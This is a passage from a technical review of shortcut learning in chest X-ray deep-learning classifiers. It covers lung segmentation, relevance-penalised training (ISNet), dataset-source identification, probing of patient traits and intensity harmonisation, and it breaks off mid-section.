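Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, compared the lungs with their surroundings more directly. They made four altered versions of COVIDx: one with only the lungs, one with the lungs cut out, one with only rectangles around the lungs, and one with those rectangles blacked out. They trained five networks separately on each version and on the original, to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal images. These were the accuracies:

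| Network | Whole image | Lungs only | Lungs cut out | Rectangles only | Rectangles blacked out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVIDNet-CXR3-A | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.847 |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-A | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.897 | 0.863 |
| AlexNet | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.910 | 0.817 |
| VGG-11 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.920 | 0.897 |

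Three of the five networks did slightly better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs. Cutting out the lungs leaves two holes whose shape might reveal something about the patient, so the blacked-out rectangles are the stricter test. With the rectangles, accuracy was still between 0.817 and 0.897. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates for the three classes, so guessing would give about 0.33.

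Maguolo and Nanni's experiment with blacked-out lungs had shown that the surroundings reveal the source. Sadre and colleagues later found that, in COVIDx, a network that loses either the lungs or their surroundings can make nearly all the same predictions from what is left. A small drop in performance after segmentation therefore doesn't mean that the network had ignored the background, since it may have switched to the remaining clues.

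The scores for lungs alone may be inflated too. All the tests used COVIDx images, where the source and the diagnosis are closely linked, and the lungs also carry traces of the source.

Two more favourable reports have the same problem. *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation* (2022) concludes that segmentation improves performance and generalisation, and reports an accuracy of 0.946 for separating normal from abnormal images in COVIDx. Swaraj and Verma's *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) reports recognising 98% of COVID-19 images after segmenting the lungs. Both used test images from COVIDx, so neither can rule out that its classifier recognised the source of the images.

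Swaraj and Verma describe one clue that can remain after segmentation. They estimate that 30% of the COVID-19 images show heart monitor leads, wires, pacemakers or similar objects, which are rare in the other classes. Many of these objects lie over the lungs.

Arias-Garzón and colleagues, who reviewed 19 COVID-19 collections, describe several other traits that change the appearance of the lungs:

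- In older people the muscles of the chest wall are thinner, so the lungs look more transparent.
- Breast tissue makes parts of the image more opaque.
- Exposing the image while the patient breathes out makes the lungs look cloudier.
- Portable machines produce different shades from fixed ones.

If such traits differ between the sick and the healthy patients in a training set, cutting the image down to the lungs does not remove them. An earlier classifier from the same research group did well in its own tests but gave unsatisfactory results at a hospital, and the group suspected that the X-ray device was the cause. The group proposed lung segmentation as a next step but did not test it.

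### Disease outside the outline

Segmentation can also remove the disease. Healthy lungs are easy to outline because they are full of air and look dark against the bright tissue around them. In pneumonia, fluid replaces some of the air and the affected area turns white. If that area touches the chest wall or the diaphragm, the visible edge of the lung disappears there, and a U-Net may leave the diseased part out of the lung outline.

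Sadre and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Their U-Net missed about 3% of the lung pixels in NIH images and about 8% in GitHub-COVID images. Sicker lungs could explain the difference, but so could poorer images or a different way of drawing the masks.

If the U-Net outlines the lungs incorrectly in sick patients, the classifier may also learn to treat the error, such as a missing corner of lung, as a sign of disease. This might be useful as long as the U-Net keeps making the same mistake, but at a new hospital it may fail for other reasons, such as a low-contrast image. Networks can also recognise an image's source from the lung outlines alone.

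Other parts of the lung disappear even when the U-Net works as intended. In a frontal radiograph, the heart overlaps part of the left lung, and the diaphragm overlaps the lowest parts of both lungs. Teixeira and colleagues found that their U-Net left out the area where lung and heart overlap, although the masks for many GitHub-COVID images included it. Leaving out that area would remove any pneumonia there from every patient's image. If the true masks also left it out, even a perfect Dice coefficient would not show the loss.

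Some findings, such as rib fractures and an enlarged heart, lie partly or wholly outside the lungs, so a classifier for many conditions needs more of the image.

One compromise is a wider mask. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, using 10,486 NIH radiographs and five findings: mass, nodule, pneumonia, fibrosis and oedema (fluid in the lungs). They shrank each mask by 5 pixels to remove specks, then expanded it by 15 pixels for a tight version or 50 for a loose one.

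Tight masks consistently made the networks worse at detecting the five findings. Loose masks recovered part of the loss by keeping the area around the heart and the edges of the lungs. One of the two network designs performed about as well overall with loose masks as with whole images, and was significantly better at recognising normal radiographs with loose masks.

All of these images came from one institution, so losing clues about which hospital took the image can't explain the drop. Shortcuts can also exist within a hospital, such as text from portable machines, but lost diagnostic information seems at least as likely here. This weakens the general claim that a lower score after segmentation is more realistic. A looser mask could keep more of that information, but it may also bring back part of a shoulder or a marker.

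### Penalising relevance outside the lungs

Another approach is to give the classifier the whole radiograph and penalise it during training if its decision depends on the background. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) call a network trained this way an implicit segmentation neural network (ISNet). It needs lung masks only during training.

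The penalty relies on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a score back to the pixels. It begins with the network's score for one class and works backwards through the layers. At each step, a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed:

*Rⱼ* = Σ (*wⱼₖaⱼ* / *zₖ*) × *Rₖ*, summed over all neurons *k* that input *j* feeds into

Here *aⱼ* is the value of input *j*, *wⱼₖ* is the weight connecting it to neuron *k*, and *zₖ* is the sum of all contributions to that neuron. If a neuron has a relevance of 5 and its three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1 to its value of 10, they receive relevances of 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The relevances at the first layer form a heatmap that shows how much each pixel raised or lowered the score.

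The ISNet then combines two goals in one loss:

total loss = (1 − *P*) × classification loss + *P* × heatmap loss

The classification loss rewards correct diagnoses, and *P*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Most of the heatmap loss comes from a background term, which the program calculates as follows:

1. Ignore the sign of the relevance, because lowering a score by means of a marker is as bad as raising it.
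2. Divide the heatmap by the average relevance inside the lungs.
3. Set all lung pixels to zero, so that only the background remains.
4. Reduce the background to one number, *r*, with a weighted average that gives the strongest pixels the most weight.
5. Calculate the penalty −ln[1 − *r*/(*r* + 1)], which simplifies to ln(1 + *r*).

The penalty is 0 for an *r* of 0, 0.69 for an *r* of 1 and 2.30 for an *r* of 9. The division in step 2 prevents the network from avoiding the penalty by shrinking all relevance equally. Without the weighting in step 4, a marker would barely affect the average because it covers very few pixels. A second, smaller term keeps the total relevance inside the lungs within a normal range, which prevents the heatmaps from going blank and their values from growing uncontrollably.

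The program has to penalise the heatmap for every possible diagnosis. If it penalised only the COVID-19 heatmap, the network could use a marker found on COVID-19 images to lower the scores for pneumonia and normal, leaving COVID-19 with the highest score. Training therefore takes longer as the number of diagnoses grows.

Bassi and colleagues compared the ISNet with a standard DenseNet-121 on whole images and with the same network on images that a U-Net had segmented. They trained all three on mixed collections and tested them on images from outside sources, first for COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and then for tuberculosis:

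| Method | Average F1, COVID-19 task | F1 for COVID-19 alone | Average AUC, COVID-19 task | Average F1, tuberculosis | AUC, tuberculosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 0.546 | 0.760 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| Segmented lungs | 0.645 | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.907 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |

The first two rows give the comparison missing from the study by Teixeira and colleagues. Segmentation raised the average external F1 in the COVID-19 task by about 0.10, so the background had probably been hurting performance. Most of the gain came from the other two classes. The standard network misclassified 608 of 1,295 images of other pneumonia as COVID-19, and segmentation reduced this to 420. The F1 for COVID-19 hardly changed, and its AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.846. In the tuberculosis test, segmentation improved the AUC but barely changed the F1.

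The ISNet did much better than segmentation, mistaking only four of those pneumonia images for COVID-19. Such a large advantage is surprising because both methods are meant to exclude the background. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the segmented network may have learned from the shape of the lungs. It may also have been hurt by errors in the lung outlines, since a bad outline at a new hospital removes part of its image, whereas the ISNet still receives the whole radiograph.

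To check that the ISNet ignored the background, the team added a triangle, circle or square to each training image according to its diagnosis. When they swapped the shapes in the test images, the standard network's F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.195. The ISNet scored 0.775 with the original shapes, with swapped ones and with none. The segmented network also stayed at about 0.62 in all three cases.

The ISNet solves only part of the problem. In the tuberculosis task, all the images with the disease came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another. The ISNet's average F1 was 0.974 on internal test images and 0.738 on outside ones. The heatmap loss doesn't stop the network from using scanner texture inside the lungs. The loss also penalises the use of real disease outside the training masks, which another U-Net drew automatically, so the ISNet inherits some of the weaknesses of segmentation.

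In daily use, the ISNet is about 70% to 108% faster than running a U-Net and a classifier in sequence, and it has almost 80% fewer weights. Developers can't match this speed and size by training a classifier on segmented images and then skipping the segmentation, because the average F1 in the COVID-19 task fell from 0.645 to 0.217 when the team tried it.

### Training with boxes around the disease

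For the second network of Luo and colleagues, radiologists drew boxes around the disease itself, whereas a lung mask marks only the area where disease might be. Two radiologists labelled each image, using the written report as a guide, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes.

The network first proposes boxes around areas that may be abnormal. It then assigns each box a probability for each of nine findings and adjusts its edges. The highest probability in any box becomes the score for the whole image. During training, the loss rises if the network puts a box in the wrong place, so a hospital token in the corner does little to help it find a rib fracture. The boxes can be anywhere in the chest, so they can include disease behind the heart.

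On internal test images, the two networks performed about equally well once they had at least 40% of the training data. The differences appeared on outside images. These are the AUCs on PadChest, the Spanish collection, including those of a standard network that trained on 179,919 extra images from CheXpert:

| Finding | Standard network | Standard, with CheXpert added | Boxes, 20% of the data | Boxes, all data |
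| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Boxes helped most with small abnormalities that can appear almost anywhere. For fractures, nodules and masses, a network trained on 5,763 images with boxes beat the standard network trained on five times as many. Adding CheXpert had mixed effects and made the standard network considerably worse at finding nodules, perhaps because software extracted its labels from radiology reports and its patients were older. For an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, the standard network was already good and boxes didn't improve the results.

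Luo and colleagues also scored how well each network located the disease, with higher scores being better. For a collapsed lung in NIH images, the network trained with boxes scored 0.55 and the standard one scored 0.04. They take such results as a sign that the standard network relied on shortcuts.

The enlarged heart is a counterexample, because the standard network located it very poorly in NIH images (0.08 against 0.79) yet classified it in PadChest as well as the other network did. Its heatmaps covered only the left side of the heart, which may be enough to judge the heart's size but doesn't match a box around the whole organ. Poor location scores can therefore result from a crude heatmap, not only from a shortcut.

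The two networks also differed in design and image size, but the result with 20% of the data makes it more likely that the boxes helped. Drawing boxes takes radiologists far longer than marking a disease as present or absent, and Luo and colleagues do not settle whether the gain is worth the extra work.

The boxes did not close the generalisation gap. For fractures, the network trained with them had an AUC of 0.96 on internal images but 0.67 on NIH images. Luo and colleagues believe that this network also learned shortcuts, though fewer than the standard network did.

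## Identifying the source after markers and background are gone

Teixeira and colleagues found that cutting radiographs down to the lungs lowered one network's F1 for identifying the source from 0.93 to 0.78. Their test used only 2,678 images, and one of the sources, GitHub-COVID, was a mixture of images with few traits in common. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran a much larger test on four single-institution collections (the NIH collection, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest). Their best network still had an F1 of 0.9896 with only the heart and lungs visible.

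The researchers sampled 100,000 frontal images from each of the four collections, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. To remove obvious differences between the files, they saved every image as a JPEG with the same compression setting, stored it at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank it to 224 × 224 for training. They also gave all images the same average brightness and the same spread of brightness. Each patient's images went either to training or to testing, so the networks couldn't succeed by remembering patients.

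### What each type of image hides

Dack and Dai used an existing segmentation model, which outlines 14 structures in the chest, to prepare four types of image:

- Lung crops are rectangles that fit tightly around both lungs, with a black patch over each top corner. They exclude the image borders and most markers and text. Every image has the same two patches, so the patches don't reveal the source.
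- Heart-and-lung images keep the pixels of the lungs, the heart, the aorta and the hila, where vessels and airways enter the lungs. Everything else is black, so a network can't use the shoulders or a marker beside the body.
- Organ maps show each structure as a flat shape and contain no pixels from the radiograph. They exclude brightness and texture, leaving only the size, shape and position of the organs.
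- Organ outlines reduce those shapes to white lines one pixel wide.

They trained three networks on each type: AlexNet, the newer ResNet50, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. These are the average F1 scores in per cent:

| Image type | AlexNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung crops | 97.82 | 99.28 | 95.43 |
| Heart and lungs | 95.46 | 98.96 | 91.64 |
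| Organ outlines | 86.27 | 88.62 | 61.31 |
| Organ maps | 85.49 | 86.59 | 68.37 |

The first two rows show that a network doesn't need markers, text or image borders to identify the source. When Dack and Dai enlarged the black patches until they covered about a fifth of the lung crop, ResNet50's score fell only to 99.15. Pacemakers and heart monitor leads over the lungs remain visible, but they can't explain correct answers on the many images without them.

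The results for outlines and maps are more surprising, because a person could hardly tell these images apart. Dack and Dai compared average organ sizes to look for an explanation. The left lung fills an average of 12.2% of a CheXpert image and 16.8% of a PadChest image, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 4.4 percentage points. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best cut-off on lung size would separate the two collections with an accuracy of about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network must therefore have combined several sizes, shapes or positions.

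### Shuffling, shrinking and editing the images

To locate the signal, Dack and Dai altered the lung crops and the heart-and-lung images in several ways and trained ResNet50 again:

| Change | Lung crops | Heart and lungs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.28 | 98.96 |
| Random edits to brightness and texture | 98.30 | 97.27 |
| Blending pairs of images (MixUp) | 97.62 | 98.21 |
| Random edits and blending combined | 95.96 | 95.06 |
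| Shuffled patches | 97.81 | 96.13 |
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 97.35 | not tested |
| Shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.67 | not tested |
| Shuffled pixels | 62.52 | 57.81 |

Shuffling patches breaks up the anatomy but keeps the texture within each patch. The score barely fell, so the network doesn't need the arrangement of the organs to identify the source.

Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels does roughly the opposite. Each pixel then stands for a 7 × 7 block of the usual input, so most of the scanner's grain and edge sharpening disappears, while the general layout and contrast remain. The score was still 93.67, so fine texture isn't essential either.

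Shuffling the pixels of every image in a different random order removes layout and texture, leaving only the brightness distribution, meaning how many pixels have each grey level. Normalisation has already removed the average and spread of that distribution. For example, four pixels with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 become identical to four with values of 110, 130, 150 and 170, but values of 10, 10, 10 and 50 would still look different. The network therefore scored 62.52 using little more than the shape of the distribution.

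Dack and Dai give only the overall score for this test, which could arise in several ways. A network that recognised one collection perfectly and guessed among the other three would be right 50% of the time, and one that recognised two perfectly would be right 75% of the time. Their network may also have been somewhat better than chance on all four.

In the heart-and-lung images, the brightness distribution also reveals the size of the organs, because everything around them is black. The lungs fill 33% of an average PadChest image but 26% of an average CheXpert image. The 57.81 for these images may therefore come partly from anatomy.

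Dack and Dai's tests support the claim that the network can do without anatomical structure when it has the pixels. They conclude that pixel intensity and texture drive the result and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant, which goes further than the tests support, since the outlines alone gave a score of 88.62. An image seems to contain several independent clues to its source, so removing one makes little difference.

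The random edits were meant to make the source harder to recognise. They included noise, blurring, sharpening and changes in contrast, but many were mild, and a network trained on edited images can learn whichever source traits survive. Dack and Dai report that applying the edits with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5 made no difference. According to their list, however, this setting controlled only the added noise, and most of the other edits had a probability of 0.5 in both runs.

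### Scanner, file, patient or position

None of these tests shows where the differences in brightness, texture and anatomy come from. There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

One remaining clue to the source is scanner processing. Zech and colleagues' network never confused two departments of one hospital, which shows that equipment and image storage can be enough to identify the source. But a collection doesn't always correspond to one type of scanner. PadChest includes images from two manufacturers, Philips and IDC, so a network that recognised the collection only by how Philips images look would miss the IDC images.

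Image processing before release is another likely reason the source can be identified. Dack and Dai mention converting only the NIH and PadChest images to JPEG, so they appear to have used the JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR, to which Johnson and colleagues had applied histogram equalisation. Equalisation changes the shape of the brightness distribution, and neither saving all four collections in one format nor normalising them undoes that change. The shape of the distribution is the main clue left after pixel shuffling.

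Resizing may have made PadChest easier to identify. Dack and Dai used a copy converted by another project, and its images were smaller than those in the other collections. If resizing to 512 × 512 enlarged them, they would look slightly blurry. ResNet50 did identify PadChest best in all four image types, but these included the outlines, where blur could matter only by affecting the segmentation.

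Differences between patients probably contribute less. In the samples used in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), 41% of CheXpert images and 25% of MIMIC-CXR images were labelled as showing fluid around the lungs. A rule that assigned every image with fluid to CheXpert and every other image to MIMIC-CXR would be right only 58% of the time on an even mixture of the two. Including age, sex and other diseases would raise that figure, but many patients at either hospital could just as well have been patients at the other, so these differences can hardly explain a score of 99%.

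Positioning is a stronger clue. About 60% of frontal MIMIC-CXR images are portable AP views, compared with 4.7% AP views among the PadChest images that DeGrave and colleagues used. By the same kind of calculation, guessing between the two collections from the view alone would be right about 78% of the time. But Rafferty and Rajan identified the same four collections almost perfectly from PA images, with the text left in, so differences in view aren't necessary to identify the source.

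The segmentation model's outlines could also carry information about the source. If the model draws the edge of the lung differently on high-contrast images than on faint ones, the outlines will vary with contrast even though they contain no pixels from the radiograph. Hand-drawn outlines for a few thousand images from each collection would show how much of the 88.62 comes from the patients and how much from the way the model draws outlines.

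Hospital and file history are hard to separate because each collection has its own hospital and its own export procedure. The results of Dack and Dai may therefore overstate the problem for developers who receive original files directly from several hospitals and can process them all in the same way. One could test this by exporting the DICOM originals of MIMIC-CXR without equalisation and measuring whether the source becomes harder to identify.

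### Detecting disease without the lungs

Some of the information outside the lungs predicts disease within a single hospital, so differences between collections can't explain all of it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained DenseNet-121 networks on about four fifths of 93,203 PadChest images to detect five conditions, and kept the rest for testing. They used whole images, images without the lungs, images of only the lungs, and two other versions with rectangles in place of exact outlines.

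For fluid around the lungs, every network had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on test images prepared the same way as its training images. For pneumonia, a network still reached an AUC of 0.74 when a black rectangle covered the lungs and everything between them. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the X-ray view had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the area around the rectangle must contain information beyond these three facts.

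Some of this may be real disease, since fluid can collect beyond the edge of a lung mask and an enlarged heart remains visible if only the lungs are missing. The team therefore showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two of them. So the networks probably did not rely on obvious signs, although they may have detected real signs that people miss.

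The team also took the networks trained on whole images and tested them on altered ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, they scored close to chance or below it for fluid, pneumonia and atelectasis. This is closer to a test of what the networks use, because only the test images changed. However, a lungs-only image is mostly black and unlike anything in the training set, which alone may cause errors. Removing the lungs leaves more of the original image intact, which favours that version.

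On ChestX-ray14, the network trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.62 for pneumonia, and the one trained with the rectangle blacked out had 0.52. This would be expected if the background clues were specific to PadChest. But the team tested all the networks on whole ChestX-ray14 images, which also put the second network at a disadvantage because it was trained only on images with a black rectangle.

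### From detecting a trait to using it

Dack and Dai did not train any network to detect disease. They showed that radiographs contain information about their source, which is only the beginning of an argument that diagnoses depend on it. The rest of the argument requires three things:

1. The diagnostic network itself responds to the source trait. A separate network trained to identify the source doesn't establish this.
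2. The source predicts the diagnosis in the training data.
3. Changing the trait while leaving the patient's anatomy alone changes the diagnostic score in the direction that the training data would suggest.

Researchers often test only whether a diagnostic network's features encode a trait. They freeze the network, replace its final layer and train the new layer to predict the trait. Glocker and colleagues did this for patients' self-reported race on CheXpert, and the AUCs for identifying White, Asian and Black patients were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.78.

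Glocker and colleagues then repeated the test with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and the AUCs were 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. This network had never seen a radiograph, so it couldn't have learned to use race in diagnosis. Even a network with random weights gave AUCs between 0.67 and 0.75. They conclude that being able to read a trait from the features is necessary for the network to use it, but not sufficient. The features of almost any image network would probably reveal a radiograph's source too.

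Researchers in natural language processing had run into the same problem. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks can encode properties of a sentence that they don't need for their task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a more direct way to test whether a network uses a property, by removing it from the features and measuring how much performance on the main task drops.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied this idea to MIMIC-CXR. For each patient characteristic, they predicted the features from the characteristic with a linear formula and subtracted the prediction. If a feature averages 3 in men and 5 in women, for example, it has the same average in both after the subtraction. They then retrained the final diagnostic layer and calculated

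dependence = AUC with the original features − AUC with the characteristic removed

Sex could be read from the features with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop for any of the 24 characteristics. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much performance depended on that characteristic, and how easily the characteristic could be read explained almost no additional variation.

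A hospital's traits may do more harm than sex did in this study, where the odds of a finding typically differed by only about 10% between men and women. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the odds of the pneumonia label were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, so recognising the hospital would help a network predict the label far more than recognising sex would here. Kim and colleagues also removed only the information about sex that a linear formula can capture, and a more flexible network could still identify sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97.

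In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues compared networks whose features revealed patients' ages about equally well, with an average error of roughly nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life in networks trained on data where age and disease were unrelated, and by 47% in networks trained on data that linked the two. Measuring how well the features predicted age would not have distinguished the two groups.

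*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by contrast, links the encoding of age, race and sex to unequal performance between patient groups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased these three traits from the features of CheXpert images, as far as a linear method can. This narrowed the gap between age groups in how often the classifier called sick patients healthy. Kim and colleagues saw no such change when they removed age along with two heart conditions, but they compared AUCs, whereas Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed cut-off. Removing a trait can shift a whole group's scores without changing how patients rank within it. A hospital trait might likewise affect the F1 score at a new hospital without changing the AUC.

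Researchers can alter an image so that it looks as if it came from a different scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest images from one manufacturer's machine. They then used a generative model to redraw the test images as if they came from the other manufacturer's machine, while largely preserving the anatomy. They compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real images from that machine.

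Classifiers trained on IDC images did worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images did better on IDC images. The redrawn images predicted the direction of the change for every combination of network design and scanner. Across 18 classifiers, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of several simple edits, such as sharpening. Part of the 0.93 comes from the two groups changing in opposite directions, and agreement on the ranking of individual classifiers was weaker (0.49, where 1 is perfect).

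So scanner appearance can affect a pneumonia classifier, but this doesn't make it a shortcut. Each classifier was trained on only one manufacturer's images, so the scanner couldn't predict the diagnosis in training. The classifiers were better or worse suited to images that looked different.

### A comparison with mammography

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) combined a Canadian collection of screening breast X-rays with two collections of abnormal cases, one of scanned films and one of digital images from China. They removed markers, labels and background and gave all images the same brightness range. A single layer trained on the features of an existing mammography network still identified which collection each image came from, with an average AUC of 0.9998.

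Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues then trained a classifier to find suspicious Canadian mammograms. Its AUC was 0.737 when trained only on Canadian images, but between 0.620 and 0.644 when they added abnormal cases from the other collections. All the normal images were Canadian, so every training image from another collection was abnormal. They conclude that the added images pushed the classifier towards detecting the source.

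One of their results is evidence against this. They also tested the classifiers on mixtures in which all the normal images were Canadian and some of the abnormal ones were foreign. If nine tenths of the abnormal images were foreign, a classifier that relied on the source would rank nearly all of them above the normal ones and have an AUC of about 0.96. The actual AUCs were between 0.648 and 0.653. The foreign collections are large enough that they probably supplied most of the abnormal test images, so the classifiers seem to have made little use of the source, even though it was almost perfectly detectable. The obvious cancers in the added collections may simply have been poor examples of the subtle findings in the Canadian screening programme.

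## Evening out intensity and texture between scanners

Unlike the single-manufacturer classifiers of Stammel and colleagues, a classifier trained on PadChest images from both manufacturers can use the scanner as a shortcut if the disease rates differ. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, give the training counts for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung:

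| Manufacturer | Training images | With pneumothorax | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | 34,683 | 29 | 0.08% |
| Philips | 34,439 | 219 | 0.64% |

Based on the machine alone, the expected disease rate is about 7.6 times higher for a Philips image. Ranking the test images by machine alone would give an AUC of 0.73. For an enlarged heart, the training rates are 8.7% and 9.3%, so knowing the machine barely helps predict it.

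Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a network pretrained on radiographs and medical text. They froze its image encoder, attached 17 small linear classifiers, called probes, at different depths, and trained each probe to detect the disease.

The last probe had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.801 on Philips images, 0.852 on IDC images and 0.875 on both together. The joint network of Zech and colleagues also did better on pooled images than on either hospital's alone. The probe's three AUCs imply that, when an image with pneumothorax and one without came from different machines, it ranked them correctly about 94.5% of the time. Ranking by machine alone would be correct for 95.2% of these pairs. The probe probably used differences between the machines, although the patients may also have differed. The IDC figure is very uncertain because only four test images from that machine show a pneumothorax.

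The team measured each probe's confidence, or how far its predicted probability was from 0.5, to see where in the network a shortcut might arise. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that noise across the whole image raised confidence in early layers, while a small square raised it in later layers. For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third of 16 blocks, which is consistent with a shortcut spread across the whole image, such as scanner noise. In NIH images, where chest drains are the likely shortcut, the curves for diseased and healthy patients separated only at block 13.

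The IDC images also have an "R" marker in the corner, so the network could recognise the machine by its noise, its marker or both. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the curves which it used. According to *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), only some of the IDC images have printed text, so comparing IDC images with and without it might help answer this.

High confidence by itself is also weak evidence when a disease is this rare. A probe that returned the overall rate of 0.4% for every image would have a confidence of 0.496, close to the maximum of 0.5.

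If a classifier uses the scanner's noise or contrast as a shortcut, the remedy is harmonisation. The methods range from adjusting two numbers per image to redrawing the whole image.

### Rescaling brightness and contrast

The mildest method gives every image the same average brightness and the same spread of brightness:

new value = *s* × (*x* − *m*) / *d* + *t*

Here *x* is the pixel's value, *m* and *d* are the image's mean and standard deviation, and *t* and *s* are the target mean and standard deviation. With targets of 128 and 22, a pixel of 90 in an image with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 becomes 22 × (−0.5) + 128 = 117.

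Sobiecki, Hadjiiski and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Severe Lung Infection on Chest Radiographs of COVID-19 Patients*, applied this formula inside the lungs. They used a target mean of 128, with a standard deviation of 22 for images from flat-panel detectors and 26 for computed radiography, an older technique. This may have made the detector type easier to recognise, because the standard deviation alone is now enough to identify it.

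Rescaling inside the lungs can also remove signs of disease. Infection makes the lungs whiter, and setting the mean intensity to 128 in every patient removes that overall difference. The classifier then has to rely on the pattern of light and dark areas.

The formula corrects differences in overall exposure and contrast. It can't correct for a machine that brightens only the middle greys, because it applies the same linear change to every pixel value. It also leaves noise and edge sharpening just as strong relative to the anatomy.

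Zunaed, Haque and Hasan (2023), in *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model*, found that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images have similar means and standard deviations but form separate clusters in the early features of a network trained to detect disease. Rescaling the images could therefore do little to remove this difference.

Zunaed and colleagues used the same formula for the opposite purpose. They gave each training image a random target mean and standard deviation, so that neither could predict the diagnosis. For comparison, they tested an existing method that exchanges broad patterns of light and dark between images. All the networks trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and these were their average AUCs on outside collections:

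| Test collection | Neither method | Random mean and spread | Exchanged broad patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BRAX (Brazil) | 0.731 | 0.761 | 0.749 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Both methods helped on all three collections, but the gains were small. The images for the network in the first column were not rescaled individually, so the comparison can't show whether random targets work better than fixed ones.

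### Matching the distribution of grey levels

Histogram matching changes the whole brightness distribution to that of a reference image or an average of several. If *F*(*x*) is the share of the image's pixels with a value of *x* or less, and *G* is the same function for the reference, then

new value = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*))

Suppose an image has ten pixels: five with a value of 20, three of 40 and two of 60. The reference also has ten: two of 50, three of 100, three of 180 and two of 200.

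| Old value | Share of pixels at or below it | New value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50% | 100 |
| 40 | 80% | 180 |
| 60 | 100% | 200 |

Half of the reference pixels are at or below 100, so 20 becomes 100. The two equal steps of 20 turn into steps of 80 and 20, which rescaling could not do.

*Predicting Mechanical Ventilation and Mortality in COVID-19 Using Radiomics and Deep Learning* describes applying this method to chest radiographs from two hospitals. The researchers averaged the curves of 80 randomly chosen images from one hospital and matched every image from both hospitals to the average curve.

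Large black areas can spoil histogram matching, as *LUMINA* (2026) shows for mammograms. They would also spoil it for radiographs masked to show only the lungs. By Dack and Dai's measurements, black would fill 74% of an average masked CheXpert image and 67% of an average masked PadChest image. Matching the CheXpert image to the PadChest image would turn its black background grey, because the 74th percentile of the PadChest image lies among its lung pixels. *LUMINA* avoids this by matching only the pixels that show tissue.

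Histogram matching can remove any difference in how machines convert exposure to grey levels, as long as a single curve describes the difference across the whole image. It should also remove most of the clue that remained after Dack and Dai shuffled the pixels. But it leaves noise, sharpening and markers in place, and it gives a fluid-filled lung as many dark pixels as a healthy one.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, trained a network to choose a brightness curve for each image. It adjusts every pixel in several rounds:

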